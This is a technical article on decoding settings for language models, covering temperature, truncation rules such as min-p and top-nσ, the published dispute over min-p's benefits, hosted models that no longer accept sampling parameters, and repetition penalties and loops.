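At a temperature of 1, a gap of nσ between logits corresponds to a probability ratio of e^(−nσ), so top-nσ is a form of min-p whose fraction depends on the spread of the logits. Tang and colleagues treat 1.9 as a typical σ. With σ = 2 and n = 1, top-nσ removes tokens below 13.5% of the top token's probability. It keeps five of the six metaphors in the first example and only "river" in the second, whatever the temperature.

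Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that σ mostly describes implausible tokens. The example supports this. If the 100,000 identical junk tokens follow the first, flatter list of metaphors, almost all the logits are equal and σ is 0.14. The cutoff then rises to 87% of the top token's probability, and only "river" remains. Changing the tail has reduced five options to one, even though the leading candidates are the same. Real tails are much less uniform, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

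Their own rule, Min-k, looks for a cliff in the sorted logits. For each position i it computes

w_i = (z_i − z_(i+1)) / (i · R)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest logits, and it cuts after the position with the largest w. Dividing by i favours drops near the top of the list. R is the same for every position, so it does not affect which one wins. Leaving it out, the flatter list with its junk tail scores 0.51 after "river", at most 0.24 after each of the next four tokens, and 2.87 after "glacier", where the junk begins. Min-k keeps all six. In the near-certain list the drop after "river" scores 4.17 and the drop into the junk only 2.30, so it keeps one. Temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor and leaves the winner unchanged.

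Ding and colleagues also keep at least 3/R tokens in case the logits are nearly equal. That number reaches two only if the most probable token in the vocabulary is at most about 4.5 times as likely as the least probable, so this minimum will rarely matter.

Min-k depends on a sharp drop in token probability. Suppose the flatter list continued past "glacier" with a seventh token a third as likely, an eighth a third as likely as the seventh, and so on. The largest score would then be the 0.51 after "river", and Min-k would discard five good metaphors. Top-nσ can also be close to greedy decoding. In tests by Roush and colleagues, it kept a median of one token per step. Both rules keep out junk tokens at high temperatures, but neither adds variety at a step where it keeps only one token.

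### One problem with different penalties

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show that many of these rules solve the same problem. Instead of choosing a token, the decoder first chooses a distribution q over tokens, namely the one that maximises

Σ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q)

subject to any limits on which tokens may have a probability above zero. Here s(v) is the model's score for token v, Ω is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, and λ is the penalty's strength.

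With λ = 0, the best distribution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. If Ω is the negative entropy, Σ q ln q, the solution is the softmax formula with λ as the temperature. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, because the slope of q ln q is 1 + ln q, which falls without limit as q approaches zero, so raising a token's probability slightly above zero always improves the objective. Top-k and top-p add the constraint that q must be zero outside the chosen tokens.

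A different penalty can do the cutting by itself. With Ω = ½ Σ q², the solution is

q(v) = max(0, s(v) − η) / λ

where η is whatever threshold makes the probabilities sum to one. This is called sparsemax. Using the logarithms of the first example's probabilities as scores and λ = 1, it gives "river" 76%, "thief" 24% and the rest nothing. With λ = 2 the split is 58%, 33% and 9% over three tokens. Unlike truncation, sparsemax changes the odds between survivors: "river" goes from 1.67 times as likely as "thief" to about three times as likely when λ = 1.

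This view separates the choice of which tokens are acceptable from the choice of how evenly to spread probability among them, which the usual settings combine. In Ji and colleagues' version of top-p, the model's own distribution determines the set of acceptable tokens, and λ affects only the probabilities within that set. llama.cpp uses the same order. The framework does not determine the values of p or λ, and its formula describes only one step at a time, not whole answers.

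### Temperature by position

Raising the temperature can make the most common answer more common, because temperature applies to each step and not to the answer as a whole. Suppose a model asked to name a boat answers "Serenity" 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time it starts with "The" and continues with one of ten equally likely names, so each of those answers has a 6% chance. At a temperature of 2, the chance of "Serenity" rises to 45% and the chance of starting with "The" falls to 55%, while the ten names that follow "The" stay equally likely.

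If temperature acted on whole answers, "Serenity" would fall to about 21%. But it acts at each position, so *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of the numbers that models pick, recomputes the probabilities at every position for each setting instead of tempering the final probability of each number. It is safer for a user to count the answers in a new batch than to assume that a higher temperature has spread them out.

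A single temperature also treats every position alike, although some can tolerate randomness and others cannot. A model may be unsure because many continuations would do, or because it does not know the one right answer, and its probabilities can look the same in both cases. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, address this with selective sampling, which switches between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling within a text. They define the sampling risk of a partial text x as

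s-risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x onward reaches the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average value of R when the sampler draws the next token v and greedy decoding finishes the text. In one of their arithmetic problems, greedy decoding continues "So the cleats cost" with 20 and reaches the correct total of 115. Forcing a 30 there instead leads to a wrong total of 105. If the sampler drew a number that led to a wrong total 40% of the time, the risk would be 0.4.

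They trained a small classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal state, because measuring it directly would mean finishing the text many times at every step. To get training examples, they took problems that greedy decoding had solved, forced each of the most likely tokens in turn at positions up to the 300th, finished each version greedily and checked the answer. When the model writes a new solution, it takes the top token wherever the classifier predicts a high risk and samples with min-p 0.1 everywhere else. On three sets of maths problems, this gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p alone, mainly at temperatures above 0.5.

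That comparison measures variety as the share of distinct word sequences among correct solutions, so it may reflect differences in wording more than in method. The classifier also needs problems with checkable answers, and a story has no answer to check. A writer can still use the idea by sampling the premise at a high temperature, keeping it fixed, and generating the rest at a low temperature.

### Choosing the settings

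La Rosa recommends choosing the model and temperature together and the truncation rule afterwards. That advice is for questions with checkable answers, but the same order also makes sense for variety, because mathematically truncation can only reduce it. Common default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0. In July 2026 the default was 0.6 in the configuration file for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces.

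1. Write down the temperature, every truncation value and the order in which the program applies them. Look for hidden defaults: llama.cpp has top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05, so someone who raises only the temperature may still have three cuts in place.
2. Switch off all truncation and collect batches at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Score each for quality and for the kind of variety that is missing.
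3. If variety rises and quality holds, keep the highest temperature that is still acceptable and leave truncation off.
4. If quality fails first, add one truncation rule at the temperature where it fails. Min-p at 0.05 to 0.1 is a reasonable start. If the program applies temperature first and junk still gets through, raise the value towards m^(1/T).
5. Compare the result with the best batch that used no truncation. If it is no more varied at the same quality, go back to the simpler setting.

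Step 4 is limited to one truncation rule because two rules together can remove more tokens than either would alone. On the first list of metaphors, top-k 3 alone keeps three tokens and top-p 0.8 alone keeps four. If a program applies top-k 3, rescales, and then applies top-p 0.8, it keeps only "river" and "thief", which together hold 81% of the rescaled probability. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against stacking truncation rules, because the recommended values for each rule are meant for using it alone.

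If the software can log how many tokens survive at each step, that number explains many failures more directly than the settings do.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Every run gives the same text | Temperature near zero, or a cut that leaves one token | Loosen the cut, then raise the temperature |
| Raising the temperature changes nothing | Truncation comes first and keeps very few tokens | Loosen the cut or reverse the order |
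| Stray symbols, foreign words or broken formatting | The cut lets in the tail | Lower the temperature, or replace top-p with min-p |
| More answers run to the length limit as temperature rises | The text has stopped making sense and never reaches an end | Lower the temperature or tighten the cut |
| Wording varies but the main idea does not | The alternatives have too little probability | Stop adjusting the sampler and examine the model |

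The share of answers that reach the length limit is a useful warning sign because nobody has to grade the answers to measure it. La Rosa flagged a model as sensitive to temperature if, between 0.7 and 1.3, that share rose by at least 20 points, the share containing the requested final-answer sentence fell by at least 20 points, or accuracy fell by at least 15 points. The change matters more than the level because some models tend to write long answers. At a temperature of 0.7, OLMo-3 reached the limit on 47% of its answers to one question set. When a language model labelled a sample of Llama 3.1's cut-off answers, it classed all those from 0.7 as coherent but unfinished and all those from 1.3 as degenerate. Reading a few of the longest answers is enough to tell which kind a batch contains.

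## When truncation helps, and which models let you set it

Truncation only removes options, so it helps produce varied text only when it keeps the text readable at a temperature that would otherwise ruin it. Tests since 2019 suggest that it does this at high temperatures and makes little measurable difference at lower ones, though it starts to help at a much lower temperature on some models than on others. The best-known argument for a larger benefit concerns min-p, and it did not hold up well when other researchers reanalysed the data. Some hosted models no longer accept sampling settings, so their users cannot set truncation at all.

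### The first large comparison used a base model

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method, mostly by continuing short openings from web documents. They looked for the method whose text was statistically closest to human writing, rather than the one whose text was most varied.

| Method | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
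|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.31 | 0.3% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 0.50 | 73.7% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.5 | 0.44 | 28.9% | – |
| No truncation | 22.7 | 0.28 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.35 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.9 | 0.39 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.8 | 0.32 | 0.3% | 0.94 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a draw from 12 equally likely options. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a passage shares with the other passages, so a lower score means more variety. Text sampled without truncation was slightly more varied than human writing by this measure, and truncation reduced the variety to about the human level.

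HUSE combines human judgement with statistics. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed. A classifier then used those ratings and the model's own probabilities to tell machine text from human text, and a high score means the classifier made many errors. Truncated sampling at first scored almost zero, even though people liked the text, because human writing regularly includes tokens that truncation rules out, so the classifier could easily separate the two. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the untruncated distribution back in, and the 0.97 is the score for this modified version of top-p.

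The table also shows that top-p's advantage over top-k depended heavily on k. The two scored nearly the same with k = 640, but the more common k = 40 produced text far more predictable than human writing.

GPT-2 Large was a base model, and its text was too random without truncation. Aligned models tend to vary too little, because post-training has already concentrated their probabilities. Truncation that reduced GPT-2 Large's variety to the human level could push an aligned model's variety further below that level.

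### The claims for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues made the stronger claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, chose their paper for an oral presentation in 2025, and it had the 18th-highest review score of all submissions.

They tested accuracy with Mistral 7B, an open model, on GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (primary-school word problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

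| Temperature | GPQA, no cut | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, no cut | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and no score at temperatures of 2.0 and 3.0 is far above that. The large gaps at those temperatures mostly reflect whether the model could still produce a recognisable choice, which it could with min-p. GSM8K is more informative because guessing doesn't work there. Min-p slowed the decline, but accuracy at a temperature of 1.5 was still only about half what it was at 0.7.

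GPT-4 Turbo compared each sampler's creative writing with text sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Min-p won 52.0% of comparisons at a temperature of 1 and 56.5% at 1.5. Untruncated sampling at 1.5 won 53.2%, so about half of min-p's advantage at that temperature came from the higher temperature.

In the last test, Llama 3 70B answered the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. For each setting, 54 people read three outputs and rated their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in every setting.

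### What the reanalysis found

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, went back to the published ratings and found that readers had also scored sampling without truncation. Those scores made up a third of the data, and the original paper did not mention them. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this in public and later added the scores to their table. These are the averages for the looser of the two thresholds they tried for each sampler:

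| Temperature | Rating | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 1 | Diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | Quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 2 | Diversity | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | Quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| 3 | Diversity | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

The original claim of a consistent advantage relied on a single statistical test that pooled every setting, including top-p at 0.1. That value is close to greedy decoding, and readers rated the diversity of its outputs at only about 2 out of 10. Beating top-p at 0.1 is little evidence of an advantage over top-p at the values people use.

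Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran twelve tests on the looser thresholds, one for each combination of temperature, rating and rival sampler. Min-p's lead was significant at the usual 5% level in five of them. But twelve independent tests at that level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive, so they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. After the correction, min-p's lead was significant only for quality at a temperature of 3, compared with no truncation.

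That is weak support for min-p, though it isn't evidence of no effect. Min-p has the highest average in every row of the table, and Bonferroni is a strict correction. The bigger problem is that everyone rated the same three outputs for a given setting, so a few stories that happened to be good could raise that setting's score with every reader. Adding more readers would not have fixed this.

The ratings indicate how large this effect can be. Sampling without truncation has no threshold to loosen or tighten, so its scores in the "low diversity" and "high diversity" halves of the study should have been about the same. At a temperature of 1, its average quality rating was 7.55 in one half and 7.96 in the other, and its average diversity rating was 7.08 and 7.66. Both gaps are much larger than min-p's lead over untruncated sampling at that temperature, which was less than 0.1 for both quality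 and diversity.

The table's quality score of 6.83 for untruncated text at a temperature of 3 is also odd, because the same setting got less than 1% on GPQA with a different model. The software that generated the stories may still have had another truncation setting switched on by default.

Readers also described their preferences in writing. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted these comments by hand and found that more readers preferred sampling without truncation than preferred min-p, and only slightly more preferred min-p than top-p.

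### A second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study. They recruited new readers, changed the scoring rubric, and replaced the three short passages with one complete story. They compared min-p at 0.05 and 0.1 with top-p at 0.9 and 0.95, and applied temperature before truncation instead of after. In their view, the results reinforced the original findings.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Min-p beat the other samplers at a temperature of 2 with its looser threshold and at a temperature of 3 with its tighter one. But in both cases its stories scored lower on quality and diversity than those it produced at a lower temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues also believe that one of min-p's averages, printed as 7.80, should be 5.80.

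Both readings can be right. Min-p's text lost less quality than the alternatives' as the temperature rose, but readers did not find the higher-temperature text better or more diverse. The study had only one story per setting, so its diversity ratings describe variety within a story and provide little evidence about variety across repeated answers.

### Giving every sampler the same number of tries

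Comparisons between samplers can also mislead when one sampler gets more tuning. If each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten equally good settings will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. A sampler tested at only one setting gets no such boost on average. In the creative-writing test, min-p was tested at roughly twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as untruncated sampling.

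Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the paper had reported the better of two win rates for min-p and the worse of two for top-p. It reported min-p's 52.01% at a threshold of 0.05, not its 50.14% at 0.01. For top-p, it reported 50.07% at 0.9, not 50.43% at 0.98. The current version of the paper gives the higher figure for top-p.

Schaeffer's blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) compares samplers on GSM8K using nine open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The experiment covered 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six thresholds for each truncation rule. To keep any sampler from benefiting from extra tuning, it drew the same number of settings at random for each one, kept the best score, and averaged these scores over 150 repetitions. The post reports that the choice of sampler made little difference on 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three.

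Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p now came out ahead on two post-trained Gemma 2 models from Google.

This search lets each sampler use whatever temperature suits it best. That is a fair test for maths problems, because nobody needs a high temperature to get one right answer. But it doesn't measure whether a sampler makes high temperatures usable, which is what matters for variety. In the current version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures on the grounds that users usually pick a specific temperature.

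They also tested variety on GSM8K, trying 20 settings each for min-p and top-p and measuring how widely the embeddings of the correct solutions were spread. Min-p offered better combinations of accuracy and spread. The search by Schaeffer and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it does not contradict this. But the result comes from one small model solving maths problems, and embeddings can differ because of wording alone. It is a reason to try min-p on one's own prompts, but weak evidence that min-p would make the plots of stories more varied.

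Nguyen and colleagues have replied mostly by revising the paper. They withdrew a claim that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, a figure that came from a search for the term that also returned many unrelated projects. They now describe the readers' comments as showing "varied perspectives" instead of frequent praise for min-p. They still conclude that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, and they cite tests by other developers in support. Schaeffer complains that many of the changes came after peer review had ended and that a public comment from Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged only some of them.

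Despite the dispute, min-p is a reasonable way to limit damage at high temperatures, but the evidence does not show that it produces better or more varied text than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.

### Thirteen models at ordinary temperatures

Min-p's largest gains came at temperatures of 1.5 and above, which few people use. La Rosa tested thirteen open models at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, using 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions with ten options each. Every model answered each problem three times at each temperature. Ten of the models also ran with top-p 0.95, top-k 40, min-p 0.05 and top-nσ with n = 1, all in the same software with the same prompts and grading.

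Without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of responses that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell.

Neither age nor family predicts whether a model is fragile or robust. Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B both came out in 2026, but only Qwen3.5 9B was fragile, and the older Qwen models in the test were robust. Post-training matters in at least one case. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which another developer built from the same base model, lost 19.

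Whether truncation helped depended on how much accuracy the temperature had already cost:

| Models | Temperature | Largest gain from truncation (points) | Upper bound on the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six robust models | 0.7 and 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Six robust models | 1.3 | 9.0 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Hermes 3, Qwen3.5 9B, OLMo 3 7B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
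| Hermes 3, Qwen3.5 9B, OLMo 3 7B | 1.3 | 21.3 | 32.7 |

On the robust models, no truncation rule detectably improved accuracy at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. On the fragile models, every rule helped at 1.3, and the best one always brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. That slightly overstates the recovery a user would get by choosing a rule in advance, because La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the scores.

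Even robust models fail at high enough temperatures. La Rosa tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B at temperatures up to 2.0. Without truncation, the accuracy of all three eventually fell to less than half its value at 0.7. Top-p delayed this drop in half of the cases, and min-p delayed it further. Top-nσ prevented it on both tasks for all three models. But top-nσ often keeps only one token per step, so it may protect accuracy largely by preventing the temperature from having any effect.

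Nguyen and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with the earlier table. They found that min-p raised Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K from 17.5% to 30.9% at a temperature of 1, while La Rosa found no gain at that temperature on a version of the same model. Nguyen and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt and La Rosa used none, and the two studies used different software to run the model. Either difference could matter, so it makes sense to test a model under the conditions in which it will be used.

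The failure to find a gain on robust models also has limits. Each task had only fifty problems, and a true gain of up to 9 points could have gone undetected. That upper bound pools versions of each model compressed to different degrees, and it rises to 16 points for the least compressed versions alone. The main set of MMLU-Pro questions covered only business, although Llama 3.1 8B again lost far more than two robust models on a second set covering all 14 subjects. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, and all ran with extended reasoning switched off.

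La Rosa measured accuracy, not diversity, so the study doesn't show how much variety a higher temperature adds. For a robust model at a temperature of 1 or below, truncation removes some variety at each step and has no demonstrated benefit, so it makes sense to leave it off unless broken answers appear. If a fragile model's accuracy collapses at 1.3, either lowering the temperature or adding truncation will recover most of the lost accuracy. Truncation is the better first choice for someone who wants variety, because it at least keeps the higher temperature.

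### Which models still accept these settings

People who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can set all of these values themselves, but the recommended values vary widely. La Rosa notes that the documentation for Mistral's assistant models suggests a temperature of 0.15, far below Llama 3.1 8B's default of 0.6. In the earlier list of six metaphors for time, "river" had a probability of 40% at a temperature of 1, which rises to 55% at 0.6 and 97% at 0.15. Someone who copies Mistral's recommendation could easily blame alignment training for uniformity that the low temperature caused.

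The company that hosts a model decides which sampling settings to accept. Anthropic tells developers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to send only a temperature or a top-p value, because the newer model returns an error if a request includes both. Developers can still raise the temperature, but they can no longer also use top-p to exclude the unlikely tokens that a higher temperature makes more probable.

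Claude Opus 4.7 went further and returns an error for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k, according to a developer's summary of Anthropic's instructions in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. The change caused errors in Cursor, a code editor that was still sending a temperature to the model through Amazon's Bedrock service. A reply in Cursor's support thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* confirms that the model no longer accepts one. Agentpedia's *API Migration*, a third-party guide, describes the same error for Opus 4.8. These accounts agree, though all of them are second-hand.

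Agentpedia recommends steering these models with prompts and the effort setting. Effort is a poor replacement for temperature if the aim is variety, because it adjusts how much work goes into an answer and does not flatten the next-token distribution. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 suggests low and medium effort to control cost and response time, and maximum effort for tasks where capability matters more than token use.

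OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to several companies' models, lists the same three settings as removed from Opus 4.7 but ignores them instead of returning an error. A user could therefore try five temperatures, get five equally uniform batches, and conclude that temperature doesn't help, even though the model never received the setting.

The documentation may not tell you whether a model's temperature setting works, because a general reference can list a default temperature even if a particular model doesn't accept other values. To check, you can choose a prompt that produces clearly different answers at the default setting and send it twenty times at the lowest temperature allowed. If the requests go through and the answers vary as much as before, the setting probably has no effect.

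## Using repetition penalties

Temperature and truncation act only on the current next-token distribution. Repetition penalties also depend on the text so far, so they can reduce loops and overused words within one answer, but they do little for variety between answers.

### Penalties on single tokens

The setting that most programs call the repetition penalty comes from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, who wanted near-greedy decoding without the repetition. They divided the logit of every token already generated by a constant θ and found that about 1.2 worked well. Division only works for positive logits, however. Dividing a logit of −8 by 1.2 gives −6.67, which makes the repeated token more likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traces the usual remedy to a 2019 fix in Hugging Face's software,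 which multiplies negative logits instead:

z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0

z′ = z · θ if z < 0

Setting θ = 1 turns the penalty off. At other values, the penalty factor is the same whether a token has appeared once or fifty times.

The presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit:

z′ = z − α_p · [c > 0] − α_f · c

Here c is the number of times the token has appeared, and the bracket is 1 if it has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty α_p is the same however often the token has appeared, while the total frequency penalty is α_f multiplied by c. After six uses, a presence penalty of 0.5 subtracts 0.5, but a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 3, which makes the token about 20 times less likely relative to any unused token.

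### The arbitrary offset

The same θ can be a mild penalty on one model and a harsh one on another. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so training does not determine where the logits sit relative to zero, but the effect of a multiplicative penalty depends on that position. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, a penalty of 1.2 on the first lowers it to about 1.67, and it remains the more likely token. If both logits were 10 higher, the probabilities before the penalty would be the same, but the penalty would lower the first logit from 12 to 10, making that token less likely than the second, whose logit is 11.

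| Added to both logits | Before the penalty | After the penalty | First token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 1.67 and 1 | 66% |
| +10 | 12 and 11 | 10 and 11 | 27% |
| −10 | −8 and −9 | −9.6 and −9 | 35% |

Without a penalty, the first token has a probability of 73% in all three rows. Subtracting 0.5 from its logit would give 62% in all three.

In five models that Hollows measured, the share of already-used tokens with positive logits ranged from 17% to 95%. Hollows also ran five models twice at θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted, and between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed. Most of those differences follow from an early split, since two texts rarely agree again after their first different word. But with a presence penalty, the two runs matched at all 40,000 positions on every model. A value of θ recommended for one model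 is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

Applying θ to log-probabilities instead of raw logits removes the problem, because it turns each used token's probability p into p^θ before rescaling. But this version barely affects confident predictions. At θ = 1.3, it lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.987. On four of seven models, Hollows could not make it suppress repetition as strongly as the ordinary penalty does at 1.15.

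### Penalties on repeated sequences

Most repeated words are harmless, but loops repeat whole sequences, so n-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. With n = 3, a story that has used "the old harbour" once cannot follow "the old" with "harbour" again. A character's name that takes three tokens can appear in full only once.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a softer version. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, a paper co-written by its inventor, describe how it looks for the longest stretch at the end of the text that also occurs earlier. It then penalises only the token that followed that stretch the last time. If the match is n tokens long and n is at least the allowed length a, DRY subtracts

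λ · b^(n − a)

from that token's logit. The usual values are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. Suppose a story contains "the lamp went out across the bay" and has just reached "the lamp went out" again. Counting each word as one token, the match is four tokens long, so "across" loses 2.45 and becomes about 12 times less likely relative to the alternatives. At a match of eight tokens the penalty is 23, which all but rules the token out. Matches cannot extend across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, and DRY never penalises these "sequence breakers" themselves, so it leaves most formatting alone.

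*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) bases a repetition penalty on file compression. A Lempel-Ziv (LZ) compressor replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier copy, so repeated text takes fewer bits to store than new text. The LZ penalty calculates how many bits each candidate token would add and raises the token's logit by α times that number. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a window of the last 512 tokens, a token that is new to the window adds 17 bits, one last used 256 tokens ago adds 8, and one last used 8 tokens ago adds 3. A token that continues a repeated passage adds between −1 and 0 bits. At the recommended α of 0.15, the penalty therefore raises a new token's logit by up to 2.7 relative to that of a token that continues a loop.

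### Why penalties do not vary the ideas

All these penalties work from the current text. A fresh answer starts with nothing written, so a penalty doesn't change the probabilities of its first token. Some programs, such as Hugging Face's, also count the words of the prompt, but every answer to that prompt then gets the same penalties. If 85% of a model's answers compare time to a river, a penalty can make an answer replace its second "river" with "stream" or "current". This enriches the answer's vocabulary, but the next answer will probably still compare time to a river.

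The published gains in variety are mostly gains in wording. Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY raised the share of distinct four-token sequences from 0.958 to 0.975, but this metric doesn't measure variety of ideas.

The penalty can count earlier answers, however, if they are placed in the context. In the near-certain distribution from the section on temperature, "river" has a probability of 97% and five other metaphors share the rest. Suppose the prompt contains nine earlier answers on separate lines, all reading "Time is a river", and the model has again written "Time is a".

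| Setting | Subtracted from "river" | Probability of "river" |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 97% |
| Presence penalty 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| DRY, usual values | 1.4 | 89% |
| Frequency penalty 0.5 | 4.5 | 26% |

DRY has little effect because the line break limits the match to three tokens, and it penalizes nine copies no more than it would one. Only the frequency penalty makes other metaphors likely, but it also subtracts 4.5 from the logits of "Time", "is" and "a". This raises the probability of any unused token relative to these ordinary words by a factor of 90. N-gram blocking with n = 4 is worse. The line break and those three words have already occurred together, so the answer cannot begin with "Time is a".

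The table also overstates how well penalties work, because it assumes that the earlier answers leave the model's own preferences unchanged. Nine rivers in the context may make a tenth more likely, just as repeated text in a loop makes further repetition more likely. And since a penalty applies to tokens, penalizing "river" doesn't affect "stream" or "rivers". A prompt that asks for an answer unlike the earlier ones at least addresses the idea rather than specific tokens. Anyone who still uses a penalty should check how far back it applies. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, so a single earlier paragraph can push all the others out of range.

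### Why loops are hard to leave

Penalties are better suited to loops. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) examines when a model that has started repeating a passage can still stop. Without truncation, it always has some chance of stopping. Top-p 0.9 removes all other tokens when one has a probability of at least 90%, so if every token of the passage reaches that level, the loop can never end. Chen and Wang fed repeated passages to eleven open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked in this way through the last ten repetitions, compared with none without truncation.

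Even with truncation turned off, the model may still take too long to leave a loop. If it is repeating a ten-token passage and each token has a 99.9% chance of continuing the loop, it will produce another full copy 99% of the time and at least a hundred more copies 37% of the time.

A penalty with a maximum size only raises the confidence at which a loop locks. With top-p 0.9, subtracting 2 from the logit raises that threshold from 90% to 98.5%, and some models become more confident than that. The presence penalty and a frequency penalty that counts only recent tokens both have a maximum. A frequency penalty over the whole text grows with each copy of the passage, and the DRY penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match.

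DRY is less effective, however, in text with many sequence breakers. If the longest run without a breaker is g tokens, a match can be at most g − 1 tokens long, which caps the penalty. For six-token runs, the cap is 4.3. Chen and Wang found that 61% of locked passages with six-token runs stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with eight-token runs. JSON records, short list items and quoted dialogue have many breakers, and loops are also most common in structured text. With default settings and no penalty, Llama 3.1 8B looped on 16% of structured prompts and 7% of prose prompts.

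Their remedy is a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, including any sequence breakers. Adding it to DRY cut loops in 1,800 structured texts from 167 to 34, and none of those 34 ran to the length limit.

### Loops in reasoning models

Ordinary chat models loop much less than they used to, but looping has returned in models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, a high-school maths contest. They counted an answer as a loop if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped on 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped on 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30% of its answers,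 while QwQ-32B, whose answers it was trained on, looped on 4%.

The last comparison suggests that small models loop because they learn their teachers' behaviour imperfectly. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. A student that can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones will spread the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most likely option, so greedy decoding picks it every time the same situation returns. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated this in small models trained on an artificial path-finding task. They found that loops also arise because a model tends to repeat the same small errors whenever it faces a similar choice.

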